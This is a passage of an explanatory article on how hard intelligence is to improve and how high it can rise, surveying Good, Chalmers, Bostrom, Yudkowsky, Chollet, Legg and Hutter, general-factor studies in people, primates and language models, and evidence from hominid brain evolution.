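# Estimating how hard intelligence is to improve and how far it can rise: analogies and general priors

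## What is being estimated, and why analogies are used

Most forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence depend on two quantities: how quickly further gains in intelligence become harder to get, and how far above the human level intelligence can rise. Both affect what would happen if AI systems took over the work of designing AI. The systems might quickly surpass their makers, improve at roughly the pace technology does now, or stall. Nobody has measured either quantity, so philosophers, economists and computer scientists estimate them from what they can observe, such as the evolution of humans from apes, the differences between people, the record of scientific research, and the physics of brains and computers.

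### Good's argument

Alan Turing thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human powers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, credits the statistician I. J. Good with describing a mechanism for this in 1959. Good's best-known statement of it is in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems build better AI systems.

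Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that surpasses its designers might still produce a successor only slightly better than itself, and that successor might improve on itself by even less. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers put Good's reasoning into numbered premises and found that it depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10 per cent increase in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The compounded gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

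In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers recounts a good test of the thesis that a schoolteacher offered at one of his talks. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would accept that conclusion. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the brain limits how far the process could go. The argument uses Good's wording but replaces designing machines with teaching, so any reason to find his version more believable has to come from facts about designing machines.

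### The difficulty curve

A marginal improvement is the next small gain in intelligence from a given level. The difficulty curve is the effort each such gain requires as the level rises, measured in researcher-years, computing power or money. For AI software, economists express much the same relation as r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

The shape of an intelligence growth curve depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If each generation of machines is twice as intelligent as the last, each gain is twice as large as the one before on a linear scale but the same size on a logarithmic one. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which Good's argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He therefore accepts only measures that fit the ordinary sense of "far more intelligent than a human", which leaves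 much to judgement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called the height of the curve at a given point recalcitrance, meaning the resistance of a system to attempts to make it smarter. In his model the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort going into improvement, which he called optimization power, divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O/R

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works through two versions of this equation. In both, part of the effort comes from outside researchers and part from the system itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, effort and recalcitrance grow together, so the rate of improvement settles towards a constant and growth is linear. Benthall gives a plausible reason to expect recalcitrance to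 rise, which is that a system would make the easily found improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. He also points out that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities. The equation can therefore sort scenarios by type, but it can't be used to predict when they would happen or how fast.

### The ceiling

The upper limit, or ceiling, is the level beyond which no system gets better. Headroom is the distance between the human level and the ceiling. In Bostrom's terms, a ceiling is the point where recalcitrance becomes infinite, so further effort produces no improvement.

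An absolute ceiling is a limit that physics or mathematics places on every possible system. A practical ceiling is the highest level that anyone can reach, and it may be well below the absolute one. Designers who improve a system in small steps can get stuck at a local maximum, a design that every small change makes worse, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers doubts that this would keep AI near the human level. He argues that the space of designs has so many dimensions that some path to improvement usually remains, and that designers can also jump to a distant design that looks promising. Both points are reasonable, but neither provides an estimate of how far AI could improve.

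Good himself had considered a practical ceiling. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he allowed that machines might turn out to be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information and for other work that needs a large memory and modest intelligence. They would translate languages and compose music at great speed, but most of the results would be uninspired. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. If it did, he added, specially bred human geniuses might one day remove it, which would make it a practical limit.

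An estimate of how far intelligence can rise must also specify which quantity has a ceiling. Benthall models a predicting agent as one that revises its probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on data. Once the agent does this calculation perfectly, it cannot become more accurate at it, and its hardware limits its speed. The supply of informative data, however, has no known bound, so an agent with perfect arithmetic can still become a better predictor. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion, because rewriting its own code gets an agent neither data nor hardware. This argument holds for a program confined to fixed resources, but it is much weaker for a system that can run experiments and buy computers. For that case, Benthall says only that the difficulty depends on the environment.

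Chalmers also distinguishes abilities by their role in the loop. Some ability has to drive it, meaning that systems with more of that ability are better at building systems with more still. His example is programming. Other abilities, such as scientific reasoning or waging war, rise only so far as they correlate with the one that drives the loop. A low ceiling on programming could therefore halt progress in every ability, whereas one on playing draughts would affect only draughts.

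An intelligence explosion needs a great deal of headroom, but not an infinite amount. Chalmers uses the word superintelligence only for a system about as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) require only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Speed can make up for some missing headroom. Chalmers imagines a being no cleverer than the physicists of the Manhattan Project that does their five years of work in one second. Such a being would far surpass any human institution even if its quality of thought could not be improved.

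### Three values of k

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what returns a system gets from cognitive reinvestment, which means using gains in intelligence to produce further gains. He described the possible answers using k, a number from nuclear engineering. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. In the first man-made critical reaction, which Enrico Fermi's group ran in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. By analogy, how fast intelligence grows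 depends on how soon the returns from reinvestment arrive as well as how large they are.

With k below 1, AI fizzles. The argument for this case comes from computer science, where many interesting tasks need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gets back log(w). If it reinvests the return, it reaches log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and the series soon levels off. For w = 1,000, using natural logarithms, the first value is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and the third exceeds the second by less than 0.00001. In his accompanying scenario, engineers can build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such machines achieve only logarithmically more than one, and human staff cost less.

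In the middle case, k is slightly above 1 and the analogy is the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades as billions of intelligent people reinvested what they discovered and earned. On this view, AI takes over a growing share of that work and the growth rate rises gradually, with each system contributing only a small part. Yudkowsky tentatively attributes this position to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year, which is very fast by historical standards.

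The argument for k well above 1 starts from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence do not seem to have become exponentially harder as humans evolved. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could quickly rewrite its software or acquire more servers, without waiting for new chip factories.

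He warns that the three cases are points on a spectrum that reduces several independent variables to one. The ceiling is one of the things this leaves out, because k describes the loop at its present level and can't be used to infer where the loop must end.

### Why the two unknowns are independent

If recalcitrance is constant up to twice the human level and infinite beyond it, intelligence rises exponentially until it reaches that level and then stops. Gains are easy, but the ceiling is low. In a second case, there is no ceiling, the system supplies all the effort itself in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence. Intelligence then grows as the square root of time. It eventually passes any given level, but each tenfold rise takes a hundred times as long as the one before, so high levels may take too long to reach to matter for human purposes.

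For this reason, a stall is poor evidence of a ceiling. In the logarithmic example, the AI gets stuck near 6.915, but ten times as much initial work would have brought it to about 9.21. It gets stuck partly because the example counts only the returns on a single batch of work. If the AI kept working, it would keep improving, though only about as fast as the logarithm of time grows.

### Why the evidence is indirect

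The most direct way to settle both questions would be to watch a system far above human level design its successors over many generations and record how much effort each step took, but nobody has observed this. Measurements of existing AI systems only show how the difficulty of improvement has changed up to their current level, so extrapolating from them requires assuming that it will follow a similar pattern beyond that level.

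Yudkowsky's account of the Chicago pile shows how that assumption can go wrong. Each time Fermi had the control rod drawn out another six inches, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. An observer with only the chart would have expected it to level off again after the final pull. Fermi predicted that this time it would keep climbing, because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky argues that no one understands the space of possible minds as Fermi understood uranium, so no one can forecast AI that precisely. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who surveyed models of technological acceleration in 2010 and found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Sandberg thought researchers would need to understand superhuman minds in general, or at least bound what such minds can do, to build one.

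Forecasters use analogies in place of a theory. Each analogy consists of a known case, a claim that AI resembles it in some relevant respect, and a conclusion about AI. Good's 1962 essay contains an early example. The known case is evolution, which took billions of years to produce a human baby, though creatures in human form existed for only about a million of them. The claimed resemblance is that engineers will find it hard to build what evolution was slow to produce. Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more, and one equal to the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

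Good's facts about evolution were sound enough for his purpose, but the likeness between evolution and progress in machines was doubtful. Good himself noted that computers could already play draughts, which a lizard cannot do at all, so machines were acquiring abilities in a different order from animals. Analogies about intelligence usually have this problem. Specialists can check the known case, often to a high standard, but they have no agreed way to check whether it is relevant to AI.

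A general prior is a belief about intelligence, or about how the world tends to work, that a forecaster holds before considering any particular case. It already covers AI, so it doesn't depend on AI resembling something else. "Easy discoveries come first" is a prior about the difficulty curve. Chalmers relies on a prior about the ceiling when he writes that the space of possible computations is vast and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting it. An analogy is weakened when someone shows that the two cases differ in a relevant way, but a single counterexample seldom overturns a prior, because a prior usually summarizes many loosely remembered cases. A forecaster who starts with a strong prior will also demand more of any analogy that points the other way.

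The same premise can lead to opposing priors. Chalmers takes the vastness of the space of possible minds as a reason to expect that it contains minds much better than ours, but in the argument for k below 1, that vastness is why such minds would be so hard to find.

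## Can minds be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Calling one mind better than another, or one gain in intelligence harder than the last, assumes that minds can be compared. A common scale would put people, apes and AI systems in a single order that stays roughly the same whichever mental tasks the tester picks. Psychologists have found something like this order among people, and biologists may have found it among primates. Computer scientists have proposed a definition of intelligence that covers every possible agent.

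### A general factor in people and primates

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that this pattern comes from a single underlying ability, which he called g, for general intelligence. Psychologists estimate g by factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few hidden quantities that would reproduce the correlations among many scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first such quantity typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance, or spread, in people's scores. Separately designed test batteries give g scores that correlate above 0.95, and g predicts education, job performance and health.

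These correlations don't show that g is a single thing in the brain. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a real capacity that causes the pattern. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the pattern also appears if each test draws on many small, independent abilities, because any two tests will then share some of them. In a later account, mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other develop.

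Even if g is real, it would be a poor measure of machine intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, note that an IQ score only compares a person with some larger group. An IQ of 130 reflects how rare a performance is, but not how much more ability produced it. Factor analysis also detects only differences between the people in the sample, so it misses any ability that they all have to the same degree.

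The evidence on primates comes from comparing species instead of individuals. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2011 study in which Reader, Hager and Laland went through more than 4,000 articles and counted reports of five behaviours in 62 species: deceiving others, extracting hidden food, innovating, using tools and learning from others. A single factor, which researchers now call G, explained 65 per cent of the variance. It correlated at 0.48 with an earlier ranking of genera from laboratory tests. In those tests, the same order held in over 80 per cent of cases, and the great apes ranked highest. A 2014 reanalysis adjusted for research effort, because scientists may report more clever behaviour in the species they watch most, and found much the same factor.

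Biologists still dispute whether G and g are the same. Some suspect that g reflects harmful mutations, which vary between individuals, while G reflects differences in brain anatomy between species. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues, who think the two are the same, cite a correlation of 0.918 between them, but that figure covers only tests where scores vary a lot. The restriction makes sense because a test that every animal passes can't reveal a difference, but it also removes tests that might have lowered the correlation.

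### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that doesn't depend on any species or sample. They began by defining intelligence in words, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

π is the agent, which can be any rule that takes the history so far and returns an action. μ is an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. In chess, for example, the reward could be for winning. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an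 environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter give the example of a test-taker asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces those four numbers and then 58, but an intelligent person answers 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), however, rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, while supporting the link between intelligence and performance in many environments.

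IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, and chess is complex enough to have a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have worked scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its starting probabilities for which environment it is in, and updates them as it observes more. It then considers every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Since Υ is the expected reward under those same probabilities, no agent can beat AIXI. Nobody can build it, however, because no program can compute K in general. Confirming that a description is the shortest would require working out which shorter programs eventually produce the right output and which run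 for ever, and Turing proved that no program can always do this. The score can't be computed exactly either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it only asymptotically computable, meaning that a program can get closer and closer to the answer without reaching it.

The measure therefore has a ceiling, but no one knows how far below it people score. Legg and Hutter suspect that a human might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A high score also does not guarantee good performance on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that no one should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI would start out knowing nothing about roads, while an ordinary self-driving system starts with a great deal of relevant knowledge.

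A more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, which is the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But an environment's weight is 2^-K, so a difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of 2^100. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that with a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum and any computable agent can score close to the maximum. To keep the original ranking, one has to say which machines are natural, and there is no agreed way to do that.

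### The case against a common scale

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He challenges those who disagree to rank eight animals from least to most intelligent, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla. The primate studies can't settle this ranking because the gorilla is the only primate on the list. Kelly writes that a squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though people outperform squirrels at most other tasks.

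He also argues from engineering that designers always face trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialists at their own tasks. This is plausible when the generalist and the specialist have the same resources, but a generalist with more resources can do better. A modern phone does arithmetic faster than a pocket calculator from the 1970s, even though arithmetic is a tiny part of what it does.

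Massive modularity, a thesis from evolutionary psychology, would explain why minds have so many dimensions. It holds that the mind consists mostly of specialised mechanisms, or modules, that each evolved to solve a particular recurring problem, such as recognising faces or spotting cheats. If that is right, there is no general intelligence for evolution or an engineer to increase, and each module has its own difficulty curve. The existence of g doesn't refute the thesis, because Thomson's explanation of g needs only many small abilities that different tests share. General improvement is still possible in a modular mind if all the modules depend on the same thing, such as the number of neurons or the speed of signals, because improving it would improve all of them.

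The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay and denied that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised in being an octopus, and a human's in being human. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also pointed out that each AI system of the time did one narrow task, such as playing Go or sorting images. This last point no longer holds, because GPT-4, a single language model, could solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

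### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Chollet also made a theoretical argument based on the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. Suppose an algorithm looks for the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point after another, never the same point twice. Averaged over every possible function, all such algorithms do equally well, including one that picks points at random.

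A coin gives a simpler example. Four tosses can produce 16 sequences. Two of them begin with three heads, and one of these ends in heads and the other in tails. Someone who always predicts heads after three heads will be right once and wrong once, and so will someone who always predicts tails. The same is true after any other start, so over all 16 sequences every method of prediction gets exactly half its guesses right.

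The mathematics is sound, but the average gives equal weight to every possible problem, almost all of which have no pattern to find. Yudkowsky points out that someone who believed they lived in such a world would still put the chance of another head at 50 per cent after seeing a thousand heads in a row. In the actual world, regularities tend to continue, and a method that exploits them can beat chance on nearly every problem people care about. Legg and Hutter similarly reply that the standard theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight all environments equally.

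The theorems support a weaker conclusion: every ranking of minds depends on an assumption about which problems count and by how much. All methods tie if every problem has equal weight. AIXI comes first under Legg and Hutter's weights, but nearly last with a perverse reference machine. A ranking useful on Earth would need weights for the problems found on Earth, and nobody has specified them.

### Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet

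Yudkowsky argues that in a world with some structure, minds can still be more or less general. His illustration uses four ways of predicting a coin. The narrowest always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is ideal if the coin has exactly that bias and poor otherwise. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias from experience. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

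(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 with no data, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. Within a couple of hundred tosses, it predicts a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time almost as well as the predictor built for that coin, and it can also handle a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. A person is more general still, and will notice if the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. The most general method is Solomonoff induction, which weights every computable pattern by its simplicity, much as AIXI does, and is also uncomputable.

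This is a good answer to the claim that generality makes no sense, because each method can do almost everything the previous one can, and more. But it only shows that some minds can be ranked. If a squirrel really is better than a person at remembering acorns, neither one's abilities include all of the other's, and ranking them overall again requires deciding how much acorns matter.

His replies to the rest of Chollet's case on specialisation are less mathematical. Humans, he says, solve a much more general problem than octopuses do, which is why people have walked on the Moon and octopuses haven't. Human brains didn't evolve for the Moon, but learning from experience works there too. He grants that the part of the brain that controls movement might fail in an octopus's body. It might be unable to learn, like the fixed 73 per cent rule, or biased but still able to learn, like a Laplace predictor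 that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Either way, he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

Chollet also argued that children who grow up without human culture never develop human intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that children have almost always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could do without them. The failure of such children is therefore little evidence of what other brains could do.

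Chollet concluded from this that intelligence can only grow together with a body and an environment. Yudkowsky agrees that a mind needs some experience, but denies that it must need a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and far surpassed human players in three days. But Go is a favourable case, because its rules are exact and a computer can play millions of games without waiting for an experiment. Yudkowsky says he sees no strong reason why scientific reasoning should be different. This puts the burden of proof on Chollet, but it isn't evidence that science works like Go.

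He also suggests checking whether arguments of this kind would rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings as much as people do, yet people are vastly more capable. Chollet's argument that intelligence is tied to its situation therefore fails this check, at least as a reason to think that nothing could far surpass humans.

Chollet's later work focuses more on measuring intelligence. In 2019 he argued that benchmark scores measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data, and that this skill doesn't imply a general ability to reason. On the podcast Mindscape in 2024, he said that language models would never be truly intelligent, though other approaches to AI might be. The Decoder, a news site, later reported his view that making models bigger no longer advances true intelligence. It also reported that his new lab,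 Ndea, aims to build systems that handle new challenges with little extra training.

Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of small visual puzzles. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Chollet calls it the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and says that a system that fails it can barely adapt. Models no longer fail it, and in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) the ARC Prize Foundation gives that model a score of 97.5 per cent. Developers have had years to train on similar puzzles, so his 2019 objection may apply to his own test. Still, anyone who tests fluid intelligence assumes that people and machines can have more or less of a general ability to adapt, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2017.

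### A general factor in AI models

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and using its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive, because the same equations apply whether or not the models think as people do.

Studies that look for a general factor in AI models' test scores usually find one. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The factor tends to be large. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), it explains almost 70 per cent of the variance. Krakauer got 90 per cent, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found the same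 pattern in creativity, reporting 81.5 per cent for 83 models across six creative domains. Earlier evidence for a single factor was weaker. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study in which a general factor explained 65.6 per cent, and a 2023 study of 29 models that found three separate factors.

Most of these shares are well above the 40 to 60 per cent typical of people, but that doesn't mean that AI models have more general intelligence. If children aged 4 to 14 took tests of reading, arithmetic and drawing, their scores would correlate very strongly, mostly because older children are better at everything. Krakauer notes that a sample of AI models has the same problem, since newer models beat older ones on all kinds of tests. Scores may also correlate because models learn from overlapping data and developers train them with the well-known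 benchmarks in mind. In *AGC-Bench*, the share was 73.6 per cent on tests scored by a formula and 85.5 per cent on tests scored by a language model, so some of the correlation may come from how the language model scores.

Krakauer partly avoided the problem of age by comparing models from the same period. Among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, one factor explained 92 per cent of the variance on four benchmarks. Among four models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, it explained only 64 per cent. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but four models are far too few to tell. Other signs of unevenness are based on more data. *Cost-Efficient Estimation* found up to three factors that were stronger than random data would produce.

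Haznitrama and colleagues also compared models with people directly. In one of their tests, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to avoid reopening boxes already known to be empty. People found it hard to remember their earlier moves. The models were given a full record of the moves but often failed to use it, especially when they received the boxes only as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Only 11 people took part, and the models date from 2025, so the gaps may have narrowed since. But the result shows how a person and a model can get similar totals for very different reasons.

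The general factor is evidence that whatever developers change from one model to the next tends to raise many abilities together. It is much weaker evidence about how far those abilities can rise. Krakauer's scale, for instance, gives 100 to the best model in his sample, so it can't show how much higher a score could go.

### What this means for the ceiling

If minds share a common scale, we can speak of one difficulty curve and one ceiling for intelligence, and progress in one area is evidence about the others. Otherwise, each ability has its own curve and ceiling, and there is no general limit. Kelly asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. On his own view, the question applies to each ability separately, and he grants that calculators and search engines have already passed us at arithmetic and memory.

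Even without a common scale, one system can be better than another at every task on a list. An adult outperforms a toddler at almost any mental task, and we can see this without weighting the tasks. The fact that intelligence has many dimensions therefore doesn't imply Kelly's prediction that no single AI will outperform people at everything they do. That prediction depends on his argument about trade-offs, which is weak if AI systems can have far more resources than a brain.

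An intelligence explosion would require even less, since only the ability that drives Chalmers's loop has to keep improving. The benchmark correlations suggest that many other abilities would improve with it, at least in systems like today's models.

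## What the evolution of humans from apes says about returns

Human evolution is the only known case in which gradual improvement turned animals with roughly a chimpanzee's abilities into animals that can design computers, so most arguments about whether intelligence gets harder to improve as it rises refer to it. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder for natural selection to produce than the last, progress should have slowed as brains improved, which fossils can partly test.

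### Brains from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago. Palaeoanthropologists estimate the brain volume of extinct species from the inside of the skull. These estimates are only rough averages, because complete skulls are rare and brain volume varies a lot within a species.

| Species | Approximate dates | Typical brain volume |
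|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | living | 390 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.3 to 1.6 million years ago | 620 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus*, early African skulls | 1.8 to 1.5 million years ago | 850 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus*, later Asian skulls | after 800,000 years ago | 1,050 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
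| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago to today | 1,350 cm³ |

The average human brain is three times the size of an *Australopithecus* brain and about three and a half times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky gives the ratio to chimpanzees as "around four times", which is a little high, but he uses it to argue that the increase was small, so the lower figure strengthens his argument.

Researchers have no skull of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, so they usually use chimpanzees as a stand-in. In *The origins of the Oldowan*, a paper about early stone tools, Carvalho and McGrew describe a dispute over this practice. *Ardipithecus ramidus*, which lived in East Africa 4.4 million years ago, differed enough from living apes to suggest that the common ancestor was more primitive than researchers had assumed. The choice of stand-in matters little for brain size, because the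 brain of *Ardipithecus* was about as big as a chimpanzee's or slightly smaller.

Brains did not grow in every branch of the human family, so the benefits of a bigger brain evidently did not outweigh its drawbacks everywhere. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain of about 500 cm³, and *Homo floresiensis*, with a brain of about 420 cm³, survived in Indonesia until well under 100,000 years ago.

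Volume is also a poor guide to computing power when animals have neurons of different sizes. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel avoided this problem by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men. About 69 billion were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. In rodents, neurons get larger as brains do, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms. Primate neurons stay about the same size, so a primate brain of human weight should have roughly as many neurons as people do, and a chimpanzee's should have about 28 billion. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, scaled up. Her method cannot detect differences in how the neurons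 connect.

### From growing brains to rising returns

Yudkowsky's argument about evolution begins with the time between species, which he puts at about 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. He admits that the names are arbitrary markers and that the intervals mean little without some idea of how much thinking improved in each. He answers that throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes all seem to show steady or slightly accelerating progress.

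The volumes in the table allow a rough check. Brains grew from about 450 cm³ some 3.4 million years ago to 850 cm³ by 1.7 million years ago, and to 1,350 cm³ by 300,000 years ago. Growth per million years rose from about 235 to 357 cm³ in absolute terms but fell from about 45 to 39 per cent in percentage terms. Whether growth accelerated therefore depends on the scale, the same problem Chalmers found in Good's argument. The skulls are too few to support much of a conclusion, but a tenfold slowdown would be obvious on both scales.

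Brain size gives evidence about the returns on brains because a body can also use its energy for its immune system or anything else that helps it survive and reproduce. Natural selection pushes the body towards a balance where a little more energy would bring the same benefit wherever it went. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If further thinking were of little use, the body would do best to use the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink. Similarly, people who already have enough light keep the same brightness when they buy more efficient bulbs, and spend less on electricity.

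Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains that better organisation must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper, for example, people may find so many new uses for it that they spend more on light in total.

Hominid brains could have grown because meat and cooking supplied more energy, even if extra brain tissue was no more useful than before. As Yudkowsky himself says, the growth shows at most that returns on bigger brains were significant. It gives almost no information about how much cleverer a brain becomes when it grows but keeps the same organisation.

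His firmest conclusion is that the whole path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* took a threefold increase in brain volume, not a hundredfold one, along with whatever changed in the wiring. This counts against the exponential hardware costs assumed in the case for k below 1.

Yudkowsky thinks that changes in the brain's wiring mattered most. He argues that an organ can change size quickly under strong selection, so humans would have evolved from apes much faster if a larger brain had been enough. Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts fit the opposite view at least as well, that much of the gain in intelligence came from having more neurons of the usual kind. That view would imply larger returns on hardware, so it doesn't support the expectation that AI progress will stall.

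### How natural selection limits the cost of each step

The amount of selection for intelligence may have differed greatly between periods of equal length. Selection pressure on brains probably rose as brains became more useful, since humans are more likely to compete by thinking better, whereas scorpions can compete by having better armour. If that pressure rose a thousandfold after *Homo erectus*, the last step to *Homo sapiens* might have taken as much selection as all the earlier evolution of brains, and intelligence would have become far harder to improve after all.

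Yudkowsky accepts that the pressure rose, perhaps by a lot. He cites a 2007 study by Hawks and colleagues which claimed that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began, though much of that may concern diet and skin colour. His reply to the objection comes from population genetics. Suppose a mutation first appears in one individual, and its carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of the population. The chance that it eventually spreads to everyone, which biologists call fixation, is about

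2s

and if it does spread, the expected time in a population of N is about

2 ln(N)/s generations.

In Yudkowsky's example, the mutation gives a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. Its chance of fixation is 2 × 0.03, or 6 per cent, so it would have to arise about 17 times, on average, to become fixed once. Fixation would take 2 × ln(500,000) / 0.03, or about 875 generations, which is roughly 20,000 years. Population size has little effect on this time because only its logarithm enters the formula. With 10,000 individuals, fixation would still take about 614 generations.

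The size of the advantage matters far more. Halving it halves the chance of fixation and doubles the time fixation takes. A mutation with a 0.3 per cent advantage becomes fixed in 0.6 per cent of cases, and takes 8,750 generations to do so. With a 0.003 per cent advantage, fixation takes 875,000 generations, nearly three times the number since the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Whether a mutation that weak became fixed would in any case depend largely on chance.

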